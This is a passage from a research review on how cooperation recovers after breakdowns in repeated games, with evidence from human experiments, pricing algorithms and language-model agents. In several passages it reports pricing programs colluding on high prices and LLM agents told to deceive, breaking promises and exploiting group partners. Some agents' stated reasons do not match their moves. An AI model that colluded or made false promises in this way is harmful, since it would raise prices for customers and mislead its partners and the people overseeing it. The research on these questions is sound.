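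Lenient learning is one response to this problem. A lenient learner ignores many of its bad results early on, assuming that its partner's experimentation caused them, and counts more of them as training continues. In Duffy and Fehr's easier stag hunt, an ordinary learner whose partner joined in one attempt out of 20 would value cooperation at 1 point, against 10 for defecting, and stop cooperating. A fully lenient learner would value cooperation at 20 points, the result of the one attempt that worked. The method is less suited to the prisoner's dilemma, where the best result of a single round comes from defecting on a cooperator. A lenient learner also overlooks losses caused by a partner that exploits it on purpose.

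### Pricing programs that return to high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that cooperation seemed to recover among Q-learning programs that repeatedly set prices in a simulated market without communicating. Sellers in this market cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Without being told to, the programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. After one program cut its price, the other cut its own too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish defection for a limited time and then cooperate again.

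The programs had experimented widely early in training, over hundreds of thousands of rounds, and their tables of estimates already contained a way back to high prices when the price cut came. Returning to cooperation they had already learned is much easier than escaping from defection when a learner knows nothing else.

*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a later experiment by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, made it harder for the programs to tell what had caused a low price. Both drops in demand and deliberate undercutting then set off price wars. The wars were harshest at first and gradually faded, so the programs also recovered from false alarms.

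*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the original test with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same pattern. The pairs charged 1.78 on average, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. After a forced price cut, 98 per cent of pairs returned to their earlier pattern of prices, taking 4.7 periods on average.

But the researchers then forced one program to *raise* its price, and the other usually responded with the same sharp cut, after which prices returned as before. In nine out of ten pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same prices. The return therefore does not show that the programs were forgiving a defection. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) had suggested that such programs may simply drift back to their usual prices after a shock.

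The pricing programs had each learned to cooperate with a particular partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired each program with one from another run, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80 per cent. Calvano and colleagues had let re-paired programs keep learning, and those programs partly restored their high profits, but only after tens of thousands more periods.

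The threat of punishment was also weaker than it looked. A one-period price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best plan for exploiting the partner raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. The programs kept cooperating because they never found that plan. Other learning methods may produce more effective punishments. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a newer kind of learner that can reach high prices within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of simulations, the punishments it learned made one-period price cuts unprofitable.

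When sellers' pricing agents start cooperating again, customers pay higher prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites some evidence of this outside simulations, from a field study in which pricing software raised profit margins only in markets with more than one petrol station. A regulator would want cooperation between sellers to collapse and stay collapsed, so a method that helps agents regain each other's trust does not always benefit everyone else.

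### Differences between models and training

A company's newer model may behave differently from its older one. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 nano, and rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes these differences mainly to how companies train their models, but the models also differ in size and data, so the cause cannot be isolated from this comparison.

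These differences affect which remedies can work. GPT-5 nano cooperated about 2 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 1 per cent after its partner had defected. Its behaviour hardly depends on what its partner does, so a partner would gain little by forgiving it or making it an offer. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after its partner had defected but nearly always did after its partner had cooperated, so a partner willing to cooperate first would have a much better chance of restoring cooperation.

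The same model can behave very differently from one experiment to another. When Pal and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about a single past round, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22 per cent after its partner had defected. An operator who needs agents to recover from a breakdown would therefore have to test them with the prompts, memory and partners they will have in use, and again after each change of model.

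## Do apologies, messages and compensation help?

An agent that defected by mistake can tell its partner so, which might prevent a long cycle of retaliation. But an agent that defected on purpose can send the same message, and if it can do so without giving anything up, a partner that cares only about points has little reason to believe it. An apology can be more believable if the sender has to give something up to make it.

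### The price of a believable apology

*Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) explains when this works. Suppose two agents play for the usual payoffs with w = 0.9. One has just defected, and its partner will defect from now on unless it accepts an apology. If the first agent means to cooperate, forgiveness would earn it 3 points a round instead of 1 over an expected nine more rounds, a gain of 18 points. If it means to exploit the partner again, forgiveness would earn it 5 points instead of 1 in the next round, after which the partner would defect for good, so the gain is only 4 points.

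Either kind of agent would send a free apology, so the partner learns nothing from receiving one. Only an agent that means to cooperate would pay 5 points to apologise. In general, a cost separates the two kinds when

gain from exploiting once more < cost of the apology < gain per round from cooperating × w/(1 − w).

The range narrows as the expected future gets shorter. At w = 2/3, forgiveness is worth 4 points to both kinds of agent, so no required amount of compensation would separate them.

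Giving up points makes the apology believable even if nobody receives them. Giving them to the partner also provides some protection against further exploitation. A partner that receives 5 points and is then exploited again loses 1 point compared with mutual defection, so it still ends up 4 points ahead.

Free signals can sometimes be honest. Ohtsubo and Watanabe discuss a model by Silk, Kaldor and Boyd in which female monkeys grunt to show peaceful intentions. Each monkey believes another's grunts until one proves false. Even a monkey that is hostile today may want peace tomorrow, so it does better to keep its credibility by not lying. Two reciprocators stuck in mutual defection are in a similar position, because both would gain from a lasting return to cooperation. A free message could be enough for them, but it doesn't protect an agent from a partner that intends to keep exploiting it.

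An apology can also work if it is impossible to fake, as Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) point out in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*. Among AI agents, a crash log that the partner can verify might serve as such an apology, since an honest agent could provide it with almost no effort and an exploiter would not have one.

An apology that comes with only a small payment can make matters worse. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, simulated populations of 100 agents that could agree in pairs to cooperate in every round. Agents sometimes made the wrong move by mistake. If an agent defected, the agreement ended and the defector had to pay a penalty, unless it made a separate payment as an apology and its partner forgave it. Agents tended to copy the strategies of higher earners.

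In the model, if an apology cost less than cooperating, agents that entered agreements, defected in every round and apologised each time took over, because each defection saved them more than the apology cost. When mistakes were frequent, this led to less cooperation than without apologies. If an apology cost more than cooperating but less than the penalty for breaking the agreement, the most successful agents cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave others who did the same. If it cost far too much, agents did better by ending the agreement and retaliating. The model assumes that someone can enforce the penalty, as with the contracts that bind AI agents.

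### Promises and compensation between people

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) compared the effects of promises, apologies and earlier lies on 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the participant passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner chose how much to return. The partner was fictitious, and returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five.

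Half the participants received false promises before the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before round 3, some received a new promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a participant passed the money. The first four rows compare people who received a message before round 3 with people who had the same history but received none. The last row compares people who had been lied to with people who had not, among those who received no message before round 3.

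| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| Promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Apology after lies | −1 | +2 | +5 | +5 |
| Earlier lies, no new message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |

The promise restored trust sooner, but it made little difference by round 6, by which time people who had received no message had seen the partner return $9 several times. The lies did more lasting damage. They removed most of the new promise's initial effect, and people who had been deceived responded much more slowly when the partner's behaviour improved.

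Lying did not pay either. Averaged over all the messages sent before round 3, a partner that lied would have earned about $3 less over six rounds than one that stayed silent. It would have earned more in the first two rounds ($12.10 a round, compared with $8.53) but less in the next four ($3.95 a round, compared with $6.48).

The apology expressed regret but did not mention the lies or offer an explanation or compensation, so a fuller apology might have worked better. Even when participants kept their money, they learned what the partner would have returned. An agent that stops relying on a partner usually gets no such information, so its trust would probably recover more slowly.

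Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, tested whether compensation adds anything to an apology. In their study, 225 students played a prisoner's dilemma against a program they believed was another student. Each player earned 3.6 points if both cooperated and 0.03 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 points and the cooperator earned none. The program cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds and then defected until most students had stopped cooperating. It then apologised and proposed that both cooperate again, along with one of several offers. The experimenter announced the last five rounds in advance, and the table shows what students did in them.

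| Offer made with the apology | Cooperative moves out of 5 | Cooperated in last round | Never cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cooperate if the student did too | 2.16 | 24% | 40% |
| To cooperate for one round while the student defected | 3.50 | 36% | 11% |
| To do so for two rounds | 3.32 | 47% | 15% |
| "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" | 3.85 | 53% | 0% |

Compensation clearly helped, but two rounds of it worked no better than one. Compared with an immediate return to cooperation, one round of compensation gave the student only 0.4 points more, so that gain can't explain much of the effect. The program gave up 3.6 points, which may have made the apology more believable. Compensation also let students see the program cooperate while they took no risk.

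The open question in the last row worked well, although Bottom and colleagues added it later, with newly recruited students. Those students asked for an average of 1.45 rounds of compensation, less than they had lost. An earlier version, "What will it take for you to cooperate again?", did much worse. Of the 43 students who received it, 26 asked for nothing, and those 26 cooperated an average of 1.15 times. Bottom and colleagues suspect that the wording seemed to shift responsibility to the injured player.

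Excuses had mixed effects. Among students who received one of the open questions and had played only five rounds before the first defection, cooperation averaged 3.60 moves if the program had admitted defecting on purpose and 2.32 if it had blamed the experimenter. When the first defection came after 15 rounds, the excuse did slightly better, but that difference may be due to chance. Every student received an apology, so the experiment does not show whether an apology alone works better than silence.

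Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether paying to apologise matters when the injured person gets none of the money. In one of their experiments, participants learned that a partner had given them only 200 of 1,000 yen and then apologised. Some also learned that the partner had paid a fee to send the apology. Those participants judged the apology more sincere and refrained from sending a complaint when they had the chance. However, in a study of people's reactions to written scenarios, an apology's cost was less strongly associated with forgiveness than with perceived sincerity (Ohtsubo and Higuchi, *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*).

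### Apologies between language models

Ufeoshi and colleagues let two copies of a language model apologise to each other after a round that neither had played but that the prompt described. Each copy could apologise in up to 30 words, and gave a reason for its decision. After seeing the other's message, each made one further move, choosing whether to cooperate. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.8.

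The 8,640 records cover three set-ups of a game scored in penalty points, which agents should want to avoid. In 480 of them, apologising added no points and the agents knew only about the latest round. In another 7,680, apologising also added no points, but the prompt described one earlier round as well, including who had apologised after it. In the last 480, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's points. In the standard version of the game, two cooperators received 2 points each, two defectors received 6 each, and a lone defector received none while its partner received 10.

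The models differed in when they apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely at other times. Mistral also apologised almost every time its partner had exploited it. Claude sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in the version with the harshest penalties.

The next table covers cases in which one agent exploited the other and then apologised. Each pair of percentages shows how often the apologising agent cooperated next, then how often its partner did. Each model had 30 such cases in the compensation experiment.

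| Model | After a free apology | Apologies with compensation | After compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% / 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% / 100% | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% / 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% / 100% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% / 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% / 43% | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% / 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% / 3% | 1 of 30 |

Mutual cooperation followed every compensated apology with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but rarely did with Claude and Mistral. Gemini's results are the best sign that compensation can matter. In its other 22 cases, Gemini apologised without paying and always cooperated afterwards, but its partner defected in 18. Claude's results point the other way, since mutual cooperation was more common without compensation, occurring in nine of 16 cases. GPT-5.5 had only one case without compensation, too few for a comparison.

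The models decided when to pay and how much, so these differences may not be effects of the payment. The payments were also too small to rule out exploiters, who could pay and still gain by defecting again. Exploiting the partner again would have saved an agent 6 or 8 penalty points compared with mutual defection, depending on the version of the game, while the average payment ranged from 3.5 points for Mistral to 5.0 for Gemini. Agents sometimes defected again immediately after paying, in nine of Claude's 14 cases and 12 of Mistral's 30.

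After mutual defection, an apology could be followed by more cooperation or less, depending on the model. When apologies were free, Claude cooperated 79 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 51 per cent if it had not. Mistral cooperated 49 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 94 per cent if it had not. GPT-5.5 always or almost always apologised, and both copies then cooperated every time.

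In one set of 30 Mistral records, one copy of the model had cooperated and the other had defected. Both apologised, at no cost, and then both defected in all 30. When the prompt also described an earlier round, both cooperated in 103 of 480 comparable cases. In nearly all of those 103, both had cooperated in the earlier round.

Some of the mismatch between words and actions may come from confusion. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and agents sometimes mixed them up in their messages. In one case, Claude suggested that both agents play Option A to avoid mutual losses and took on two of its partner's penalty points. Both agents then defected. Mistral often recommended Option A as a way to rebuild trust after its partner had exploited it. Clearer instructions would help an agent that means to cooperate but picks the wrong option more than forgiveness would.

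The reasons that agents gave were also an unreliable guide to whether cooperation would follow. When an agent had exploited its partner and gave "repair trust" as its reason, both copies of the model cooperated next in about 74 per cent of cases for Claude and 23 per cent for Mistral. These figures are for agents that also knew about one earlier round.

Each record ends after one further move, so the results don't show whether cooperation would have lasted. Every agent also faced a copy of itself. GPT-5.5 might respond differently to an apology from Mistral. An operator whose agents deal with other companies' agents would need to test mixed pairs.

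Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a similar gap between words and actions. They adjusted the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, to make its answers more forgiving, and another model rated them as such. But in a game where a partner had earlier kept everything that Qwen sent, stronger adjustments led Qwen to send less money. It often sent about $30 out of a possible $100, and described this as a careful way to rebuild confidence. A test based on what agents say could therefore rate them as more forgiving when their actions have become less forgiving.

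### Messages over a longer game

Free messages helped in the 30-round games that Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran with Gemma 3 12B, in which one move in ten went wrong. After each choice, an agent could send its partner one sentence to read before the next round. Neutral agents, told only to maximise their own points, chose to cooperate after mutual defection 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without. If the two agents chose independently, at least one of them would try cooperation in about 39 per cent of such rounds with messages, up from 17 per cent without.

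In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped both could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and in most of the remaining rounds. A message can get two agents that have been retaliating at different times to start cooperating in the same round, which benefits both of them even though the sender gives up nothing by sending it.

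Messages promising cooperation help only if agents usually keep their word. Neutral agents lied about 1 per cent of the time. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also instructed some agents to deceive their partners, and these agents broke their promises to cooperate 84 per cent of the time. In pairs, the partner could respond by defecting. When the researchers used the payoffs from the games to simulate competition between types of agents, deceptive agents died out if messages were allowed. Without messages, they could persist in about a quarter of the simulated cases.

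A simple program that searched a deceptive agent's private reasoning for telltale words did no better than chance at identifying its false promises. Another program, which read the model's internal activity, perfectly separated false promises from sincere ones, though the sample included only 25 sincere ones. An operator might be able to use such a detector on its own agents, but would not normally have access to the internal activity of other operators' agents.

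Deception was much more rewarding in groups. In a second game, four agents shared a supply of apples, and each could either harvest them or clean up the waste that slowed their growth. Agents earned nothing for cleaning. The table shows average earnings per round when one deceptive agent joined three agents instructed not to deceive or take advantage of others.

| | Deceptive agent | Each of the others | Group total |
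|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |

In games with messages, deceptive agents claimed to be cleaning in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more often than in games without messages, which raised the group's total, but the deceptive agent took more than the whole increase, so the others together ended up with less. In the Barcelona experiment, by contrast, the leaders' messages left everyone better off.

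More openness about past behaviour would probably not have solved the problem, because the agents could already see a record of who had harvested and who had cleaned. They had no way to punish the deceptive agent alone, since the apples would run out for everyone if they stopped cleaning. They would have needed a rule that let them fine an agent or exclude it from the harvest.

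## When should cooperation be offered, and how much exploitation does the offer risk?

After mutual defection, an agent has to cooperate to find out whether its partner is a reciprocator or a permanent defector. The partner can exploit this offer, and the longer the agent keeps it open, the more it can lose. Whether the risk is worth taking depends mostly on how much of the game is left.

### The price of an overture

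Suppose an agent and a tit-for-tat partner are defecting on each other, and the agent cooperates once. It earns nothing in that round because the partner copies its last defection. The partner cooperates in the next round, but if the agent has gone back to copying, it defects in that round, and from then on the two take turns exploiting each other. To reach mutual cooperation, the agent has to cooperate for a second round before it sees the partner's response to the first. The table shows what each plan earns at w = 0.9.

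| Agent's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep defecting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cooperate once, then copy the partner | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 23.7 |
| Cooperate twice, then copy the partner | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

A two-round overture to a tit-for-tat player therefore gains 17 points. Against a permanent defector, it costs one point in the first round and another in the second, which takes place with probability 0.9, so the average loss is 1.9 points. If p is the chance that the partner reciprocates, the overture pays when

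17p > 1.9(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 10 per cent. For other values of w, the condition is

p > (1 − w²)/[w(3 − w)].

| w | Expected rounds | Gain from a reciprocator | Loss to a permanent defector | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 197 | 1.99 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 17 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 7 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |

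The loss is nearly the same in every row, but the gain shrinks quickly as the future gets shorter, so an agent with little time left has to be much more confident in its partner. When both sides know how many rounds remain, the required confidence rises with every round the agent waits. For an agent that would cooperate to the end, it is about 11 per cent with ten rounds left, 22 per cent with five and 67 per cent with two.

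A more cautious agent could cooperate once, defect in the second round, and then cooperate from the third round on only if the partner cooperated in the second. This risks one point instead of 1.9 and lowers the break-even chance at w = 0.9 to about 6 per cent. It works in theory because tit for tat responds only to the last move. But a person or a language model might treat the offer as a trick if their first cooperative move was met with a defection.

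### Partners that don't answer

Offering cooperation to a grim-trigger player loses as much as offering it to a permanent defector, because neither will ever reciprocate. A partner that cooperated in the past may still be a grim-trigger player. Suppose that six out of ten potential partners play tit for tat, two play grim trigger and two always defect. Knowing that a partner used to cooperate rules out only the permanent defectors, so the chance that it will reciprocate rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If the agent itself caused the breakdown, no offer will restore cooperation with the remaining 25 per cent, who play grim trigger.

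A language model can also be such a partner. In the answers that Pal and colleagues collected, GPT-4o never cooperated after a round in which it had defected, so an offer to cooperate would have failed with those prompts.

Errors make it harder to interpret a partner's apparent failure to reciprocate. If one move in eight goes wrong, a tit-for-tat player will appear not to reciprocate a single cooperative move 22 per cent of the time. If the agent offers cooperation for two rounds, its partner can reciprocate in the second and third rounds, and a tit-for-tat player will appear to do so in neither only about 5 per cent of the time. An agent that began with even odds that its partner was playing tit for tat would lower that probability to 20 per cent after seeing a defection in the second round, and to 6 per cent after seeing another in the third. It is therefore worth waiting for the third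 round before drawing a conclusion.

### Waiting for the other side

Even two reciprocators that recognise each other may stay stuck in mutual defection, since each would prefer the other to go first. At w = 0.9, the agent that makes an offer earns 27 points on average, while the one that receives and answers it earns 32. But each round of mutual defection leaves both 2 points worse off than cooperating would. Waiting is better only if the partner has more than about a 30 per cent chance of making an offer in any given round.

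Delay would also make sense if the agent could learn something by waiting, but in mutual defection it usually can't. The exception is a breakdown with an outside cause, such as a technical fault that somebody is about to repair. An offer made before the repair would go unanswered even if the partner were willing to cooperate.

### Early and late betrayals

The history before a betrayal also affects how easily people return to cooperation. Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008), in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, had 138 students play a prisoner's dilemma against a program they believed was another person. The students first read a text about the benefits of cooperating. The program defected twice in a row at the start, after five rounds, after ten rounds or not at all. It then cooperated for 30 rounds whatever the student did, and the experimenters announced the last ten of these in advance.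 A second experiment with 108 students repeated this design and added questions about the partner. The table shows how often students cooperated in the last ten rounds.

| Program defected in | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| No round | 88% | 83% |

Cooperation stabilized within about five rounds of the program's return, but at a lower level if the program had started by defecting. Students' opinions of the partner right after the defections statistically accounted for the difference, but their anger did not, and it had largely faded by the time the end was announced.

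Trust may have recovered less than cooperation did. In the last round of the first experiment, when nobody could retaliate, 62 per cent of students cooperated if the program had never defected, compared with 53 per cent if it had defected at the start and 49 per cent if it had defected after ten rounds. Those gaps could be due to chance, but with both experiments combined, students who had experienced any defection cooperated significantly less in the last round than those who had not.

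The comparison between early and late betrayal has a weakness. Students who faced defection from the start played 32 rounds, while those who faced it after ten rounds played 42, so the early group had seen ten fewer cooperative moves. The early group also had no previous cooperation to return to, so they were building trust after a bad start. Harford and Solomon (1967), in *"Reformed sinner" and "lapsed saint" strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, called a partner that turns from defection to cooperation a reformed sinner, and one that changes in the opposite direction a lapsed saint.

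Bottom and colleagues report that in Komorita and Mechling's 1967 experiment, a betrayal did less damage to later cooperation after ten cooperative rounds than after four. In Bottom and colleagues' own experiment, by contrast, emotions were stronger and cooperation was lower when the betrayal came after 15 rounds than when it came after five. Their program kept defecting until most students had stopped cooperating, whereas Lount and colleagues' program defected only twice. A long record of cooperation may help people overlook a short lapse but make a sustained one feel worse, though none of these experiments varied both the length of the record and the length of the lapse.

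Neither program varied how long it defected before it started cooperating again. These experiments therefore show how the timing of a betrayal matters, but the case for offering cooperation early still depends on the arithmetic.

### Small concessions, announced in advance

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), a plan for escaping a deadlock in which neither side trusts the other enough to negotiate. One side declares that it wants to reduce tension and then makes a series of small concessions, explaining each one and inviting a response. It keeps making them for some time even if no response comes. It spreads the concessions over different areas so that none of them leaves it badly exposed, and keeps the ability to retaliate.

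In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement could shorten the overture from two rounds to one. The overture normally has to last two rounds because a tit-for-tat player learns of it only after the first is over. If the partner believes an announcement, or sees the agent's move before choosing its own, it can respond in the same round. At w = 0.9, the overture then gains 20 points from a reciprocator and loses only one to a permanent defector, so it breaks even when the chance that the partner is a reciprocator is about 5 per cent, down from 10. However, a partner that moves second also knows for certain that it can exploit the offer.

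*Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested whether that certainty undermines the plan. Each of 96 people faced a simulated player that cooperated half the time for ten rounds. For the next ten rounds, it either continued as before or announced a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation and followed it. In the final ten, it always cooperated. Some participants chose before the simulated player, some after it and some at the same time.

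People cooperated more with the conciliatory player in all three cases, including when they chose second. The difference lasted through the final ten rounds, when the simulated player no longer retaliated when exploited. Without the conciliatory strategy, people who chose second cooperated less than the others, so choosing second did tempt people to exploit the other player. The experiment can't show which part of the strategy worked, because the comparison group received neither the announcements nor the change in behaviour.

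Bottom and colleagues summarise two later tests by Lindskold's group. In the 1983 test, combining conciliatory moves, cooperative messages and measured retaliation worked best for getting competitive people to cooperate. In the 1986 test, the same combination improved relationships damaged by threats, insults or challenges. Specific messages helped, but a general statement of cooperative intent, backed by conciliatory moves, worked best.

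The plan has some support outside the laboratory. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of relations between countries. Both suggested that reciprocity generally wins an adversary's cooperation if one side also makes unilateral offers to break out of mutual defection.

AI agents could follow most of Osgood's plan unchanged, since they can announce a concession in one sentence and make it in the next round. The closest test so far is a single one by Yao and colleagues, in which one unannounced concession restored cooperation between two Gemini agents. The test did not include an agent that might have exploited the concession.

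### Does an offer look weak?

If an agent offers cooperation straight after a partner defects, the partner may conclude that defecting carries no penalty. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, compared a program that always cooperated with one that always defected and one that played tit for tat. Their results cover 30 rounds in each of six versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In most versions, people exploited the program that always cooperated, and they cooperated most with tit for tat. In one version, the experimenters presented the payoffs in a way that encouraged people to cooperate from the start, and constant cooperation worked best.

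Only six participants or groups faced each program in each version. The researchers had planned to use 120 rounds per person but kept only the first 30, because play against one program affected play against the next, even though participants believed they had a new partner each time. This suggests that a bad experience can make it harder to accept the next partner's offer to cooperate.

Lount and colleagues' program also cooperated unconditionally for 30 rounds, yet most students did not exploit it. The students had read a text in favour of cooperation, and most had already cooperated with the program before it defected. They also didn't know it would never retaliate again.

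A time limit on an overture protects against exploitation more directly than a tough reputation does. At w = 0.9, a partner that responds to a two-round overture by cooperating earns 32 points on average, including the 5 it gets in the first round. If it exploits both rounds and the agent then stops cooperating, it earns 17.6. A partner that cares only about points therefore does better by cooperating if it expects the offer to end. If the agent would keep cooperating regardless, the partner could earn 50 points by defecting throughout.

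The evidence is mixed on whether an agent should show that it can retaliate before offering cooperation. Several experiments between 1955 and 1975 found that people were most likely to return a concession when the person making it had more power to punish than they did, and least likely when that person had less. This may be because a concession from a powerful party looks voluntary, or because people see little chance of exploiting such a party for long.

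In a different experiment, an opponent responded to a participant's first penalty in one of several ways, then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Participants cooperated more at first if the opponent had retaliated with an equal penalty than if it had retaliated with a penalty of 5 or 20 points. This advantage soon faded, probably because the opponent did nothing when participants exploited its promises. Not retaliating at all was not significantly less effective than matching the penalty. In another experiment, with 120 people, adding tit for tat to Osgood's plan did not improve on the plan alone.

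These results give an agent little reason to prolong mutual defection just to look strong. How it responds when a partner exploits the offer seems to matter more. In 1971, Bixenstine and Gaebelein tested a program that was slow both to retaliate and to forgive. It retaliated 60 per cent of the time after one defection, 80 per cent after two and always after three, and it returned to cooperation on the same schedule. People cooperated more with this program than with one that copied every move immediately. Slow forgiveness prevents a partner from making up for a long period of exploitation with one cooperative move and then exploiting the agent again, but it also requires a sincere partner to keep offering cooperation for longer.

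### Starting with a small part of the work

An agent can also limit its risk by offering to cooperate on only part of a job. Suppose two agents share ten equal tasks, each a prisoner's dilemma with a tenth of the usual payoffs, and they are defecting on all ten. One agent cooperates on a single task for two rounds. If its partner reciprocates, the agent extends the offer to the other nine tasks in the third round. A tit-for-tat partner copies the agent's previous move on each task, so the two don't cooperate on everything until the fourth round.

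| Overture at w = 0.9 | Gain from a reciprocator | Loss to a permanent defector | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks at once | 17 | 1.9 | 10% |
| One task, then the rest if answered | 14.1 | 0.19 | 1.3% |

An agent that starts small earns about 3 points less if its partner is a reciprocator, because full cooperation arrives later. Starting small is still the better choice unless the chance that the partner will reciprocate is above about 37 per cent. After a serious collapse, when that chance may be only a few per cent, a small offer can be worth making even if a full one is not.

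An opportunist can pass a small test by cooperating on one task in the second round, giving up only 0.2 points. If that persuades the agent to cooperate on everything in the third round, the opportunist can defect and earn 5 points instead of the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection. Raising the stakes in several steps makes this harder, because the opportunist has to cooperate for longer before it can gain much by defecting.

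The economist Joel Watson developed a theory of partnerships that start small. Neither partner knows whether the other intends to betray it, and the stakes grow as long as both cooperate. If the stakes grow slowly enough, a partner that intends to betray has little reason to wait, so most betrayals come early, when they do the least harm. But if the stakes are about to jump, that partner gains more by waiting until after the jump to betray.

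Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson tested a simple version with people in 2019. Participants played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and some could decide how to divide the stakes between the rounds. These players learned to put more on the second round, which raised their earnings. The benefit was larger when players chose the division than when the experimenters imposed the same one.

Small offers may also be less persuasive, since people tend to return a favour more fully when the giver sacrificed more. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, began with a large gesture when he visited Jerusalem in 1977. He lost support at home and in the Arab world and could not take the visit back, which made his offer of peace more believable to Israelis. Software agents, however, can often split their work into many small, checkable pieces, so they may be able to build up evidence quickly without making a large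 concession.

### How quickly each side responds

Slow reactions make defection more tempting and overtures more expensive. In the games so far, a partner reacts to each move in the following round. Suppose instead that it reacts d rounds later. An agent that defects on it can then collect 5 points a round for d rounds before the partner retaliates. If the partner never cooperates again after that, steady cooperation earns at least as much as defecting only when

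w^d ≥ 1/2.

At w = 0.9, the threat of retaliation is enough to deter defection if retaliation arrives within six rounds, but not if it takes seven. When responses are delayed by d rounds, an agent offering cooperation must cooperate for d + 1 rounds, until the first response arrives. With a delay of five rounds, it gains 7.7 points if its partner is a reciprocator and loses 4.7 if its partner is a permanent defector. The chance of meeting a reciprocator that it needs to break even therefore rises from 10 to 38 per cent.

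Experiments with people support the first of these effects. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) describes how Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players change their moves at any time during a game, and found more mutual cooperation when players could react faster. Fast reactions help only if players have complete information. When news of a partner's moves arrives late, two agents can react to different versions of events. The economists Drew Fudenberg, Yuhta Ishii and Scott Kominers proved that cooperation is still possible in theory if players wait long enough for late news to arrive before they respond.

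Nishimoto and colleagues tested how delay affects language-model agents. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their moves once a second. Each change took effect, and became visible to the partner, only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest using the delay to exploit anyone.

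With both models, mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, lowest with a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, and partly restored at 15 or 20 seconds. As the delay grew, the share of time in which one agent exploited the other rose and then fell, while the share in which both defected hardly changed. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and decided to defect, though the retaliation may not have arrived yet.

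Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. A longer delay makes defecting more attractive, but it also slows retaliation, so players can retaliate fewer times before the game ends. They reproduced the pattern with simple simulated players that usually played tit for tat. The rest of the time, these players defected more often as the delay grew.

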